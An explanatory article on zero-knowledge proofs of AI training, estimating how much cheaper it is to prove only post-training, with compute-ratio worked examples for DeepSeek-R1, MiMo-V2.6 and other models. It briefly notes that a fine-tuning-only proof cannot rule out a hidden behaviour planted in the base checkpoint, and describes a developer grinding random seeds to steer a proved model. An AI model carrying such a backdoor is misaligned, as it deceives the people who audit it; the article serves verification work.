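# Post-training compute and the cost advantage of proving only fine-tuning

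## What a proof of training covers and why fine-tuning looked cheap to prove

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that running a declared training procedure on declared data produced a particular AI model. The prover, usually the model's developer, produces the proof, and the verifier, who might be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, checks it. Most work uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that the prover carried out a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its private inputs. A developer can therefore keep its training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret.

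The obstacle to proving training is that it takes far more computation than the training itself, and the amount grows with how much training is proved. One way to reduce it is to prove only the last part, fine-tuning, on the assumption that this part is small. That assumption is weaker than it was, because some developers now say that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, uses at least as much compute as pretraining.

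### From random weights to release

A language model begins as random numbers. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of data. Training proceeds in steps. At each step the model makes predictions on a batch of data, a loss function measures the error, and an optimizer shifts the weights a little to reduce it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write the step in this form:

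θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; xₜ), ηₜ, sₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, xₜ the batch, ∇L the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), ηₜ the learning rate (which sets how far the weights move), and sₜ the optimizer's running memory of earlier steps. Pretraining applies this rule repeatedly to produce the base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

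Everything after pretraining is post-training. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the answer tokens. Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that people, or another model, prefer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the update favours the high-scoring ones. As Liang and colleagues point out, the common preference and RL methods change the loss but not the network, so the update step keeps the same basic form from the start of pretraining to release. But RL also requires generating rollouts before the model can learn from them, so a proof that includes this step has more computation to cover.

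Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, means any further training of an existing model. A popular, less resource-intensive version is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 trains two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the frozen matrix. The two hold 65,536 numbers in total, so the optimizer has 256 times fewer to adjust.

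### What the proof states

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of a proof of training, in which the prover shows that it has "correctly trained a committed model based on a committed dataset". A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a large piece of data. After publishing it, the prover cannot change the data without detection, but the fingerprint does not reveal the data.

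A proof of training shows that a procedure was followed, which guarantees less than it may seem to. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, observe that training also depends on a random seed, which determines, for example, the initial weights and the order of the data. A dishonest prover can train many models honestly, each from a different seed, and then prove the one whose flaws suit it best. They found that with 1,000 seeds, such a prover could push up to 13.4% of a model's confident predictions towards the opposite class. Their experiments used simple classifiers, not language models, but a faster proof system would not close this gap because it lies in the statement being proved.

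Graphics processors train models using floating-point arithmetic, with rounding that depends on the hardware. The proof systems discussed here mostly work over finite fields, where arithmetic is exact, so the prover first converts the model to fixed-point numbers. In a June 2026 preprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object that such a proof verifies a different computation from the one the chips performed. They consider this tolerable when proving a model's output but not when proving its training.

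### One proved step

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol for low-rank adapters (the system is now called VeriLoRA). The protocol is convenient to follow because it takes the operations in the order training performs them.

The prover begins with commitments to the weights and the training data, and draws a batch. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model layer by layer, and the prover must prove the output of every layer. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The prover proves these sums with a technique called sumcheck. To check a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms, the verifier sends a random challenge in each of n short rounds, and the prover answers each with a small polynomial. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing. Other functions, such as the softmax that turns scores into probabilities,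 do not break down into additions and multiplications. For those the prover uses a lookup argument, which shows that every input-output pair in the computation appears in a table of valid pairs.

The prover then runs the backward pass from the last layer to the first, computing the gradients and proving that computation with the same tools. Liao and colleagues found this pass more awkward than the forward pass because the derivatives introduce more functions that need lookups.

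The prover proves the update, a short calculation that sets each new adapter matrix to the old one minus the learning rate times its gradient.

The proof must also link each step to the next. The prover commits to the updated weights, and the following step must start from that same commitment. Otherwise, a prover could present a thousand correctly computed steps from a thousand different runs. In the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, each iteration ends with a commitment to the current weights and a proof covering all iterations so far. Each proof incorporates the previous one, so the verifier's work stays the same however long the run. The earlier *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combined proofs across layers and training steps without following the order in which training produced them.

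### Why the cost accumulates

Nesting reduces the verifier's work but helps the prover much less, because the prover must still prove each step. Liang and colleagues explain that "every step adds a forward pass, a backward pass, and an optimizer update". Tan and colleagues make the more general point that when a proof retraces the training process, the prover's work is proportional to the number of iterations.

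Tokens matter as well as steps. A proof has to account for all the intermediate values in the computation, including the output of each layer at each token and, in training, the gradients. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured how this plays out in low-rank fine-tuning. As they lengthened the input from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the cost of opening the commitments to the frozen weights (showing that the values in use match the fingerprint) stayed nearly constant, while the work on intermediate values grew. A rough model of the bill, for a given network, is therefore:

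proving cost ≈ steps × (fixed cost per step + cost per token × tokens per step)

For large batches, the second term dominates, and the total work grows with the number of tokens processed. The approximation underestimates the work for long sequences, because the work required by attention (the operation that relates tokens to one another) grows faster than the sequence length. A larger network raises both terms.

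Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a single adapter step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it, and a full training run has many steps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), describes training as "orders of magnitude more complex" to prove than inference, the running of a finished model. Liang and colleagues call a proof of the full process "prohibitively expensive" for models of this kind. They instead prove that the finished weights reach a stated score on inputs that an auditor picks after the commitment. The computation this requires does not depend on the length of training, but the proof does not cover the training itself.

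### Starting the proof halfway

A less drastic way to reduce the work of proving is to prove a shorter stretch of training. A stage-wise proof uses the same techniques but starts the chain of commitments at a trained checkpoint instead of at random weights. In the protocol of Liao and colleagues, the pretrained weights enter as a frozen input. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, likewise prove that a released model was produced "from a public initialization" under a declared training program, with commitments that also tie the run to a list of data sources and licences.

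A proof of fine-tuning alone does not show what data, procedure and amount of compute produced the starting checkpoint, or whether somebody planted a hidden behaviour in it. If the checkpoint is private, the verifier also cannot tell from the proof whether that checkpoint is the base model the developer names.

### The thin slice

The argument for proving only fine-tuning is that fine-tuning is a small part of training and the cost of a proof grows with the amount of training proved, so fine-tuning should account for a small part of the cost of proving all of training. The second premise holds up reasonably well, subject to differences in what a unit of each kind of training costs to prove. The first is an empirical claim about how developers spend their compute, and papers on verifiable fine-tuning tend to cite a different fact in its support.

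Fine-tuning looked like it would take little compute to prove because few weights change. Xia and colleagues call adapter methods "the natural starting point because only a small adapter changes" while the base model stays fixed. Akgül and colleagues restrict their proofs to adapter updates and claim feasibility only for pipelines that use them. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, Shang and Chen (2026) give proofs that the change from the base model to the fine-tuned one stays within a limit on size, rank or sparsity. They also show that a succinct proof of this type is impossible unless the change has some such structure.

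Training an adapter changes few weights but can still take a lot of computation, because the forward and backward passes go through every layer of the full model. The prover can skip the gradients and updates for the frozen matrices, and doesn't have to commit to a complete new set of weights after each step. This reduces the work of proving each step but not the number of steps, so an adapter run of a million steps would still require proving a million forward and backward passes.

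Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write in their preprint that pretraining "remains the largest single block of training compute", but they use this as a reason to prove pretraining first, not to skip it. They also argue that pretraining a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token, is architecturally the simplest case, and that every later model inherits from its pretraining: "if pre-training is not verifiable, nothing downstream is". Their claim about compute, even if true, is too weak to support the assumption that fine-tuning is a thin slice of the total. Pretraining could be the largest block at 95% of the total or at 55%. If all compute took the same work to prove, proving the remainder would take about a twentieth of the work of proving the whole in the first case and about half in the second. They also describe RL as "increasingly load-bearing for frontier capability"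 and list it among the things their design does not yet cover.

Part of the trouble is that the word "fine-tuning" covers two different jobs. In one, a customer sends data to a provider and pays for an adapted copy of an existing model. The customer worries that the provider skimped on the training. *vTune*, a proposal for checking such services that appears on the website of the company Ritual, describes providers with an incentive to "avoid the expense of training entirely, or cut corners". The run is typically short, the adapter is small, and if the base model is public, the customer can compare its fingerprint with the one in the proof. Neither party needs a proof of pretraining, because a stage-wise proof shows whether the provider did the fine-tuning. Most of the systems above that prove fine-tuning are designed for this job or something close to it.

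Fine-tuning can also mean a frontier developer's post-training, the whole sequence of supervised, preference and RL stages that turns a new base model into a product. Post-training may update all of the weights, and its RL stages can run for as long as the developer finds them useful. The base model is often secret, and the verifier may well be a regulator who cares how it was made, which a proof of post-training alone doesn't cover. The low cost of proving a customer's adapter run is therefore weak evidence that proving post-training would also be cheap.

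Even if fine-tuning is a small share of training, proving it can still take too much compute to be practical. *vTune* describes zero-knowledge proofs as "impractical for fine-tuning, especially on state-of-the-art LLMs". Anyone planning a proof therefore has to work out separately how many times more compute it takes to prove the whole run than post-training alone, and whether proving post-training alone is practical.

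## How to calculate the saving, and what to count

Two numbers determine how much more it costs to prove a whole training run than to prove only its post-training. The compute ratio, r, is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute, both counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The relative proof cost, k, is the cost of proving one FLOP of post-training divided by the cost of proving one FLOP of pretraining.

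Suppose pretraining took P FLOP and each one costs c to prove. Proving pretraining then costs cP. Post-training took rP FLOP, at a proving cost of kc each, so proving it costs krcP. The saving factor, S, is the cost of proving both stages divided by the cost of proving post-training alone:

S = (cP + krcP) / (krcP) = 1 + 1/(kr)

P and c cancel, so anyone can estimate S without knowing what a proof costs. For the same reason, S doesn't show whether either proof is affordable. The formula assumes that the cost of a proof grows in proportion to the compute it covers, which is roughly true for large batches. It also ignores the cost of linking one stage's proof to the next.

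With k = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Compute ratio r | Saving factor S | Share of the full proving cost avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 99% |
| 0.0375 | 28 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 25% |

S falls fastest when post-training is small. At r = 0.2, post-training is only a sixth of the run, yet S has already dropped from 101 to 6. S is therefore very sensitive to errors in r when r is small. Estimating r as 1% when it is really 4% overstates S by a factor of about four, though it hardly changes the share of the cost avoided.

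Since k and r enter the formula only as a product, a high proof cost (k) has the same effect on S as a long post-training run (r). At r = 1, raising k from 1 to 3 lowers S from 2 to 1.3, the same as tripling post-training compute. Lowering k to 1/3 raises S to 4. The values of S below all use k = 1 so that they differ only in r, though there is no reason to expect k to be exactly 1, because RL involves generating and grading answers as well as training on them.

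### Two ways for the saving to shrink

If a developer's pretraining uses 100 units of compute, its post-training uses 1, and each unit costs $1 to prove, then proving everything costs $101 and proving only post-training costs $1. Leaving pretraining out saves the developer $100.

For its next model, the developer repeats the same pretraining run and adds RL until post-training also uses 100 units. S drops from 101 to 2 because proving post-training now costs $100 instead of $1. Leaving out the pretraining proof still saves $100.

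Now suppose the developer has a fixed budget of 101 units and moves compute out of pretraining until the two stages use equal amounts. S is again 2, but leaving pretraining out of the proof now saves only $50.50.

The two cases call for different responses. In the first, a developer that couldn't afford to prove pretraining still can't, and proving only fine-tuning is no longer a cheap alternative. In the second, proving pretraining has become cheaper, so there is less reason to skip it. S can fall to 2 in either case, so a planner needs the absolute size of both stages to tell which case applies. The number of releases also matters, because a developer that builds several models on one base needs to prove that base only once.

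### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Developers seldom publish the FLOP used in each stage. They more often publish GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) or cost, and the three measures give different values of r for the same run.

As a rule of thumb, running a token through a network, as in generation, takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the weights that the network uses on a given token. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, because the backward pass adds about 4.

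RL incurs both costs, 2 to generate each token and 6 to train on it. Pretraining and RL run the same network, so the parameter count cancels and the ratio depends only on tokens:

r ≈ (8 × RL tokens) / (6 × pretraining tokens)

For supervised fine-tuning, the ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute is the number of tokens trained on (counting repeats) divided by the number of pretraining tokens. RL uses as many FLOP as pretraining once it has generated and trained on three quarters as many tokens.

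The rule leaves out attention, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an early-2025 analysis from a research institute that tracks AI compute, corrects for this. DeepSeek R1 uses an unusually arithmetic-heavy form of attention, and at a typical length of 4,000 tokens Epoch estimates that generation takes 4 FLOP per active parameter instead of 2. Its total is still 8, because it assumes that the first update reuses the forward pass from generation and computes only the backward pass.

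Getting from GPU-hours to FLOP requires one more number, utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is lower in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining, the chips process a long text all at once, whereas in RL they generate answers one token at a time and spend much of each step fetching weights from memory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, another Epoch AI study, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. The midpoints are 0.25 and 0.125, so a GPU-hour of RL does about half as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining. If a developer uses equal GPU-hours for the two stages, r in FLOP is about 0.5 and S is about 3, whereas calculating S from GPU-hours would give 2.

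"About half" is imprecise, since taking opposite ends of the two ranges gives anything from a seventh to four thirds. Denain and Wu also give inconsistent figures for RL. The appendix to their study puts the 10th and 90th percentiles at 0.01 and 0.10, well below the range in the main text. The appendix implies medians of about 0.03 for RL and 0.23 for pretraining. With those medians, equal hours would mean an r of about 0.14 and an S of about 8.

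A ratio in dollars also depends on the price of the hardware. If both stages run on the same chips at the same rental price, the ratio in dollars equals the ratio in GPU-hours. Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. If a developer pretrained at the lowest price in that range and did RL at the highest, its ratio would be twice as high in dollars as in GPU-hours. Budgets can also include staff and data, which should not be counted in r.

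FLOP is the right unit for estimating how much work a proof takes, because the prover has to account for arithmetic. When a chip sits idle waiting for the slowest answer in a batch, training gets more expensive, but there is no extra arithmetic to prove.

### DeepSeek-R1 worked through

DeepSeek has published more than most developers about both training stages of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Even so, published figures for the model's compute ratio differ by a factor of five, and DeepSeek's own training settings point to a lower ratio than any of them.

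R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active on each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 3 × 10²⁴. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. These figures imply that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format DeepSeek used for much of the work.

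DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first experiment in reasoning, from V3-Base using RL alone. Its version of RL samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above their average. When R1 came out in January 2025, DeepSeek had not disclosed how many answers this took. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, and an average answer of 4,000 tokens, which makes about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, this comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI later described this as about 20% of the cost of pretraining, which gives an S of 6. It took the numbers of questions and answers from an earlier DeepSeek project and called them the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation.

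DeepSeek later published the hours in a supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero trained on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Multiplying these gives 101,376 GPU-hours, in line with the 101,000 in DeepSeek's cost table. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) round this to 100,000 in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and describe it as 3.75% of R1-Zero's "pre-training compute". That percentage is correct as a ratio of GPU-hours, which gives an S of 28, but it isn't a ratio of FLOP.

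The H800's 16-bit peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 100,000 GPU-hours at full speed would come to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is already less than Epoch's early estimate. At a utilisation of 0.05 to 0.20, the total is between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 0.6% to 2.4% of pretraining, which puts S between 43 and 168. If DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for RL as well, the chip's peak would be about 1.5 times as high, and the same utilisation would give an r of 0.9% to 3.6%.

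The training settings, which DeepSeek had by then disclosed, provide a check on the hours. The expanded version of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes 512 answers per step and 5.3 million in all, whereas Epoch had assumed 65,536 per step and more than 500 million in all. The average answer length appears only in a graph. If it was between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, R1-Zero generated 21 to 53 billion tokens. The rule of 8 then gives between 6 × 10²¹ and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, for a compute ratio of only 0.2% to 0.5%.

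| Basis for R1-Zero | r | S |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's early estimate of FLOP | about 20% | 6 |
| GPU-hours, unconverted | 3.75% | 28 |
| GPU-hours converted at 5–20% utilisation | 0.6–2.4% | 43–168 |
| Answers counted, at 4,000–10,000 tokens each | 0.2–0.5% | about 190–480 |

The last row is probably the best guide to a proof, because it doesn't depend on an assumed utilisation. It does depend on an assumed average answer length, but r would be only about 2% by the rule of 8 even if every answer had run to DeepSeek's cap, which was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. Attention over texts that long would add a good deal, but not enough to bring r to 20%.

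Dividing the last row's FLOP by what the chips could have done in 101,000 hours gives a utilisation of 2% to 4%. That is below the main range in Denain and Wu but inside the one in their appendix. In early 2025, Epoch AI called even a utilisation of around 5% unrealistically low for RL. DeepSeek's description of its system suggests where some of the time went. The same chips alternate between generating answers, running the models that help to score them, and training. After each phase, the system moves that phase's models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next.

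DeepSeek released R1, not R1-Zero, as its main product. Training R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating data for its supervised fine-tuning took 5,000. Including R1-Zero, the total is 147,000 GPU-hours, which is 5.5% of pretraining GPU-hours and gives an S of 19.

Whether to count all 147,000 GPU-hours depends on what the proof is meant to show. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to write example solutions, fine-tuned V3-Base on a cleaned-up set of them, and applied RL to the result. It used that intermediate model to write most of a larger set of about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned the original V3-Base on the larger set and applied RL again. R1's weights were therefore produced from the base model by one round of fine-tuning and one round of RL. R1-Zero and the intermediate model affected R1 only through its training data.

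A proof covering just this chain of weights would be small. The 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times, which comes to 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second round of RL ran for 1,700 steps. If it kept the batch size and answer lengths assumed for R1-Zero, it added 1 to 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Together the two stages took less than 0.2% as much compute as pretraining, so S is between 550 and 1,000. For the same released model, S can be 19 or close to 1,000, depending on the unit and on whether the proof has to cover the origin of the data.

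### Deciding what belongs in each stage

Developers often add a mid-training phase, which fits neatly into neither stage, between the bulk of pretraining and the start of post-training, for example to teach the model to handle longer texts. For V3 this phase took 119,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek lists separately from both pretraining and post-training. With R1's full 147,000 GPU-hours, r is 5.3% and S is 20 if the mid-training hours count as pretraining, or 10% and 11 if they count as post-training. It is sensible to divide the stages at the checkpoint where the stage-wise proof starts. R1's training started from V3-Base, which had already been through mid-training, so those hours count as pretraining. The 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent turning V3-Base into the V3 chat model don't count in R1's ratio at all, because R1 branched off before them.

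Generating synthetic data takes about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter of the model that writes it, and if that model belongs to another company, this compute doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Epoch AI gives the example of Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft trained on data generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. A proof that Microsoft trained the model on a committed dataset could leave out the data generation. Proving where the dataset came from would mean covering that step too, which only a party with access to o3-mini's weights could do. Leaving out data generation lowers r, and can lower it a lot for a model trained largely on another model's answers.

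Using a model as a grader raises r. A grader that reads an answer uses about 2 FLOP per token for each of its active parameters. If it is the same size as the model in training, RL takes 10 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 8, and if it has ten times as many active parameters, RL takes 28. R1's reward models share its architecture, but DeepSeek used preference scores from such models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round. For mathematics and code, it mostly used simple programs that compare the final answer with a reference or run tests, which add almost no FLOP. DeepSeek also ran an older copy of the model in training to keep the new one from drifting too far from it, which adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token throughout.

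Many RL systems also generate answers that they never train on. If all the answers to a question receive the same score, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them, so the training recipe of Khatri and colleagues filters such questions out. Generating the discarded answers still takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If a fraction f of the generated tokens is kept, the total compute is 2/f + 6 FLOP per parameter for each token trained on. Discarding half the tokens raises this from 8 to 10, and discarding three quarters raises it to 14. To build R1's fine-tuning data, DeepSeek instead sampled several solutions to each problem and discarded the incorrect ones.

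A verifier may well object if the proof leaves out discarded answers, even though they were never used to update the weights. A prover free to drop answers without explanation could steer the model by choosing which ones to keep. If the declared procedure includes a filter, the proof has to show that the prover applied it, which means accounting for both the kept and the discarded answers.

Failed runs and experiments are easier to exclude because the final weights don't descend from them, so a proof of training doesn't need to include them. DeepSeek's figures already omit most of this work. The V3 hours exclude earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 hours exclude preparatory experiments with a smaller model on a different chip, the A100.

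Other developers report their experiments and final runs together. Post-training the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) took about nine days, during which the developers ran each stage several times with different settings. For supervised fine-tuning they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. If only one of the four runs led to the released model, counting all of them makes that stage look four times as large as the part that needs a proof. One reason to include the other runs anyway is that a prover that trains many models and proves only its favourite can exploit the choice, as Tan and colleagues showed with random seeds. But adding their hours to r wouldn't be enough to rule that out, since the verifier would also need to know that the list of runs was complete.

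The same problem is much larger in a company's accounts. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates for the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo family of video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

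The formula should therefore use the cost of the model's final RL run, not the developer's total spending on RL. Suppose that a company spends $100 million on a model's final pretraining run and announces that it spent $100 million on RL over the same year. Using the full RL figure gives an r of 1 and an S of 2. If only a tenth of the RL money went into the final RL run, as OpenAI's overall share would suggest, r is 0.1 in dollars and S is 11. Allowing for RL's lower utilisation halves r to 0.05 and raises S to 21. The tenth is a guess, because Denain and Wu do not separate research on RL from research on pretraining, and a company that had settled on its RL method might put far more of the money into the final run. If half the money went into that run, r would be 0.25 after the same adjustment for utilisation, and S would be 5.

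## What published training runs show

Where developers have published enough to count the arithmetic in both stages, RL has so far used less than 1% as much as pretraining, so S is above 100. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, claims that post-training took more compute than pretraining for one of its models, but its announcement gives neither the amounts nor the unit. The unit could matter a great deal, because r for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a recent model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, is about 0.4% in FLOP but about 17% in dollars.

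In the table, (d) marks a figure the developer disclosed, (e) an estimate by Epoch AI, and (c) a calculation from those figures. All values of S assume k = 1.

| Model and date | Unit | Pretraining | Post-training | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ (e) | RL only: 1.5 × 10²³ (e), from 140,000 H100-hours (d) | 0.4% (c) | about 270 (c) |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | FLOP | over 4 × 10²³ (c) | RL only: 4 × 10¹⁹ (e) | under 0.01% (e) | over 10,000 (c) |
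| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | FLOP | 7.6 × 10²⁴ (c) | RL only: 2.7–3.7 × 10²² (c) | 0.36–0.49% (c) | 200–280 (c) |
| The same | Dollars | about $15 million (c) | RL only: $2.6 million (d) | 17% (c) | 7 (c) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, September 2026 | FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁴ (c) | RL only: 1.0–1.3 × 10²² (c) | 0.23–0.31% (c) | 330–450 (c) |
| The same | Dollars | about $9 million (c) | RL only: $0.9 million (d) | 10% (c) | 11 (c) |
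| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | More than pretraining (d) | over 100% (d) | under 2 (c) |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Not stated | 15% of total (c) | 85% of total, including continued pretraining (d) | up to 570% (c) | 1.2 or more (c) |

### Two low ratios from 2025

Nvidia developed Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI converted these hours to FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is typical of pretraining. At the 5% to 20% that Denain and Wu assume for RL, the total would be 2.5 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. This would lower r to 0.06% to 0.25% and raise S to 400 to 1,600.

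Microsoft's RL stage for Phi-4-reasoning was far smaller. It ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 answers per problem, or about 46,000 answers. To estimate the compute, Epoch AI took an average answer length of 10,000 tokens from the middle of a graph, which gives 460 million tokens. It then multiplied that total by 14 billion parameters and 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Including generation raises the 6 FLOP to 8, which increases the estimate by only a third.

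Both estimates leave out supervised fine-tuning. Before RL, Nvidia trained its model partly on data generated by DeepSeek-R1, much as Microsoft used data from o3-mini. Much of this data consisted of worked reasoning. Training a model on another model's output is a form of distillation, and it probably reduced the amount of RL needed. Some of the student's ability came from the teacher's RL, but the student's total doesn't include that compute.

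For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the compute used to train its teacher, R1, can be added to the post-training total. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's post-training, about as many as Nvidia used for RL, so adding them roughly doubles the hours and leaves r below 1%. Pretraining R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a verifier wanted Nvidia's proof of post-training to cover all of the teacher's training, r would rise to almost 9% and S would fall from about 270 to between 12 and 13. The same calculation isn't possible for Phi-4-reasoning, because there is no public figure for the training compute of its teacher, o3-mini.

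### MiMo-V2.6: cheap in FLOP, less so in dollars

Xiaomi released the weights of MiMo-V2.6 in September 2026. Luo Fuli, who leads its language-model work, said the model's training was very likely the largest single RL run in open source so far, according to 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). If she is right, the run is a good test of how far RL has caught up with pretraining among open models.

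*MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026) contains the numbers needed to calculate r. Xiaomi pretrained the Pro model, which has 42 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens, and the smaller Flash model, which has 15 billion active parameters, on 48 trillion. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Pro and 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Flash.

Each RL step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 25,000 rollouts. The rollouts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each because the model was mostly working as an agent, writing and testing code over many turns. That comes to 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step, or 81 to 111 billion over the 30 steps for which each model trained. For Pro, the rule of 8 gives 2.7 to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is 0.36% to 0.49% of pretraining compute.

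Xiaomi spent $2.62 million on RL for Pro and $850,000 on RL for Flash over just under six days, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Better than DeepSeek'*. The totals fit an earlier report in The Standard, *Xiaomi's AI models training cost over HK$240,000 per hour*, which describes a live page on which Luo showed the two runs together costing up to $31,000 an hour.

Epoch AI puts the cost of DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining at about $6 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, pretraining would cost about $15 million for Pro and $9 million for Flash. RL therefore cost about 17% as much as pretraining for Pro and 10% for Flash, even though it used less than 0.5% as much arithmetic.

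The roughly 40-fold gap between the two ratios for Pro needs explaining. At $2 per hour, $2.62 million buys 1.31 million GPU-hours. If the chips were comparable to H100s, they could have done 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. The published tokens account for less than 1% of that, which is below even the bottom of Denain and Wu's lower range for RL utilisation, about 1%. Xiaomi's prices show a similar discrepancy. Generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of Pro's RL budget, or $10 to $14 per million tokens kept for training, whereas Xiaomi sells the finished model's output for $0.87 per million tokens.

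Idle or inefficient hardware accounts for some of the gap, and it adds no work to a proof. Xiaomi lists interruptions including memory errors, a cluster failure and a grader that became unreachable over the network. Pro, like most large models now, sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" sub-networks, and at one point this routing gave a group of chips more than 30 times the average load. Xiaomi may also have paid more than $2 per hour, or included the cost of the machines that ran the agents' code.

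But some of the gap is probably arithmetic that the rule of 8 misses:

- **Attention.** Ten of Pro's 70 layers attend to the whole preceding text. With an average of 65,000 preceding tokens, they add about 60% to the arithmetic per token. Pretraining began with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, where the addition is smaller, so the net effect is to raise r by about 40%.
- **Reprocessing.** Xiaomi updates the weights while long rollouts are still in progress, and the model then has to reread each unfinished rollout before continuing it. If this happened four times to every rollout, it would add 8 FLOP per parameter per token and double the total.
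- **Discarded rollouts.** Xiaomi drops groups of rollouts that all pass or all fail. If it dropped three quarters of everything it generated, that would add another 6 FLOP per parameter for each token kept.
- **Grading.** The graders are themselves language models, and they inspect code and run tests before giving a score. They took 12.7% of the budget. If a dollar of grading bought as much arithmetic as a dollar of generation, they added only about 0.6 FLOP per parameter per token.

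All four together would raise r to about 2% and lower S to about 50. These are deliberately high guesses, so the true r is probably lower. The GPU-hours would support a higher r only if the chips did a lot of work that the token counts don't include. At 5% to 20% utilisation, for example, r would be 3% to 12% and S would be 33 to 9.

The training phase of RL took 43.5% of Pro's budget, almost exactly as much as generation. By the usual rule, training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so a dollar spent on generation bought only about a third as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on training. It is therefore hard to estimate the work of proving an RL run from its budget unless the developer also publishes token counts.

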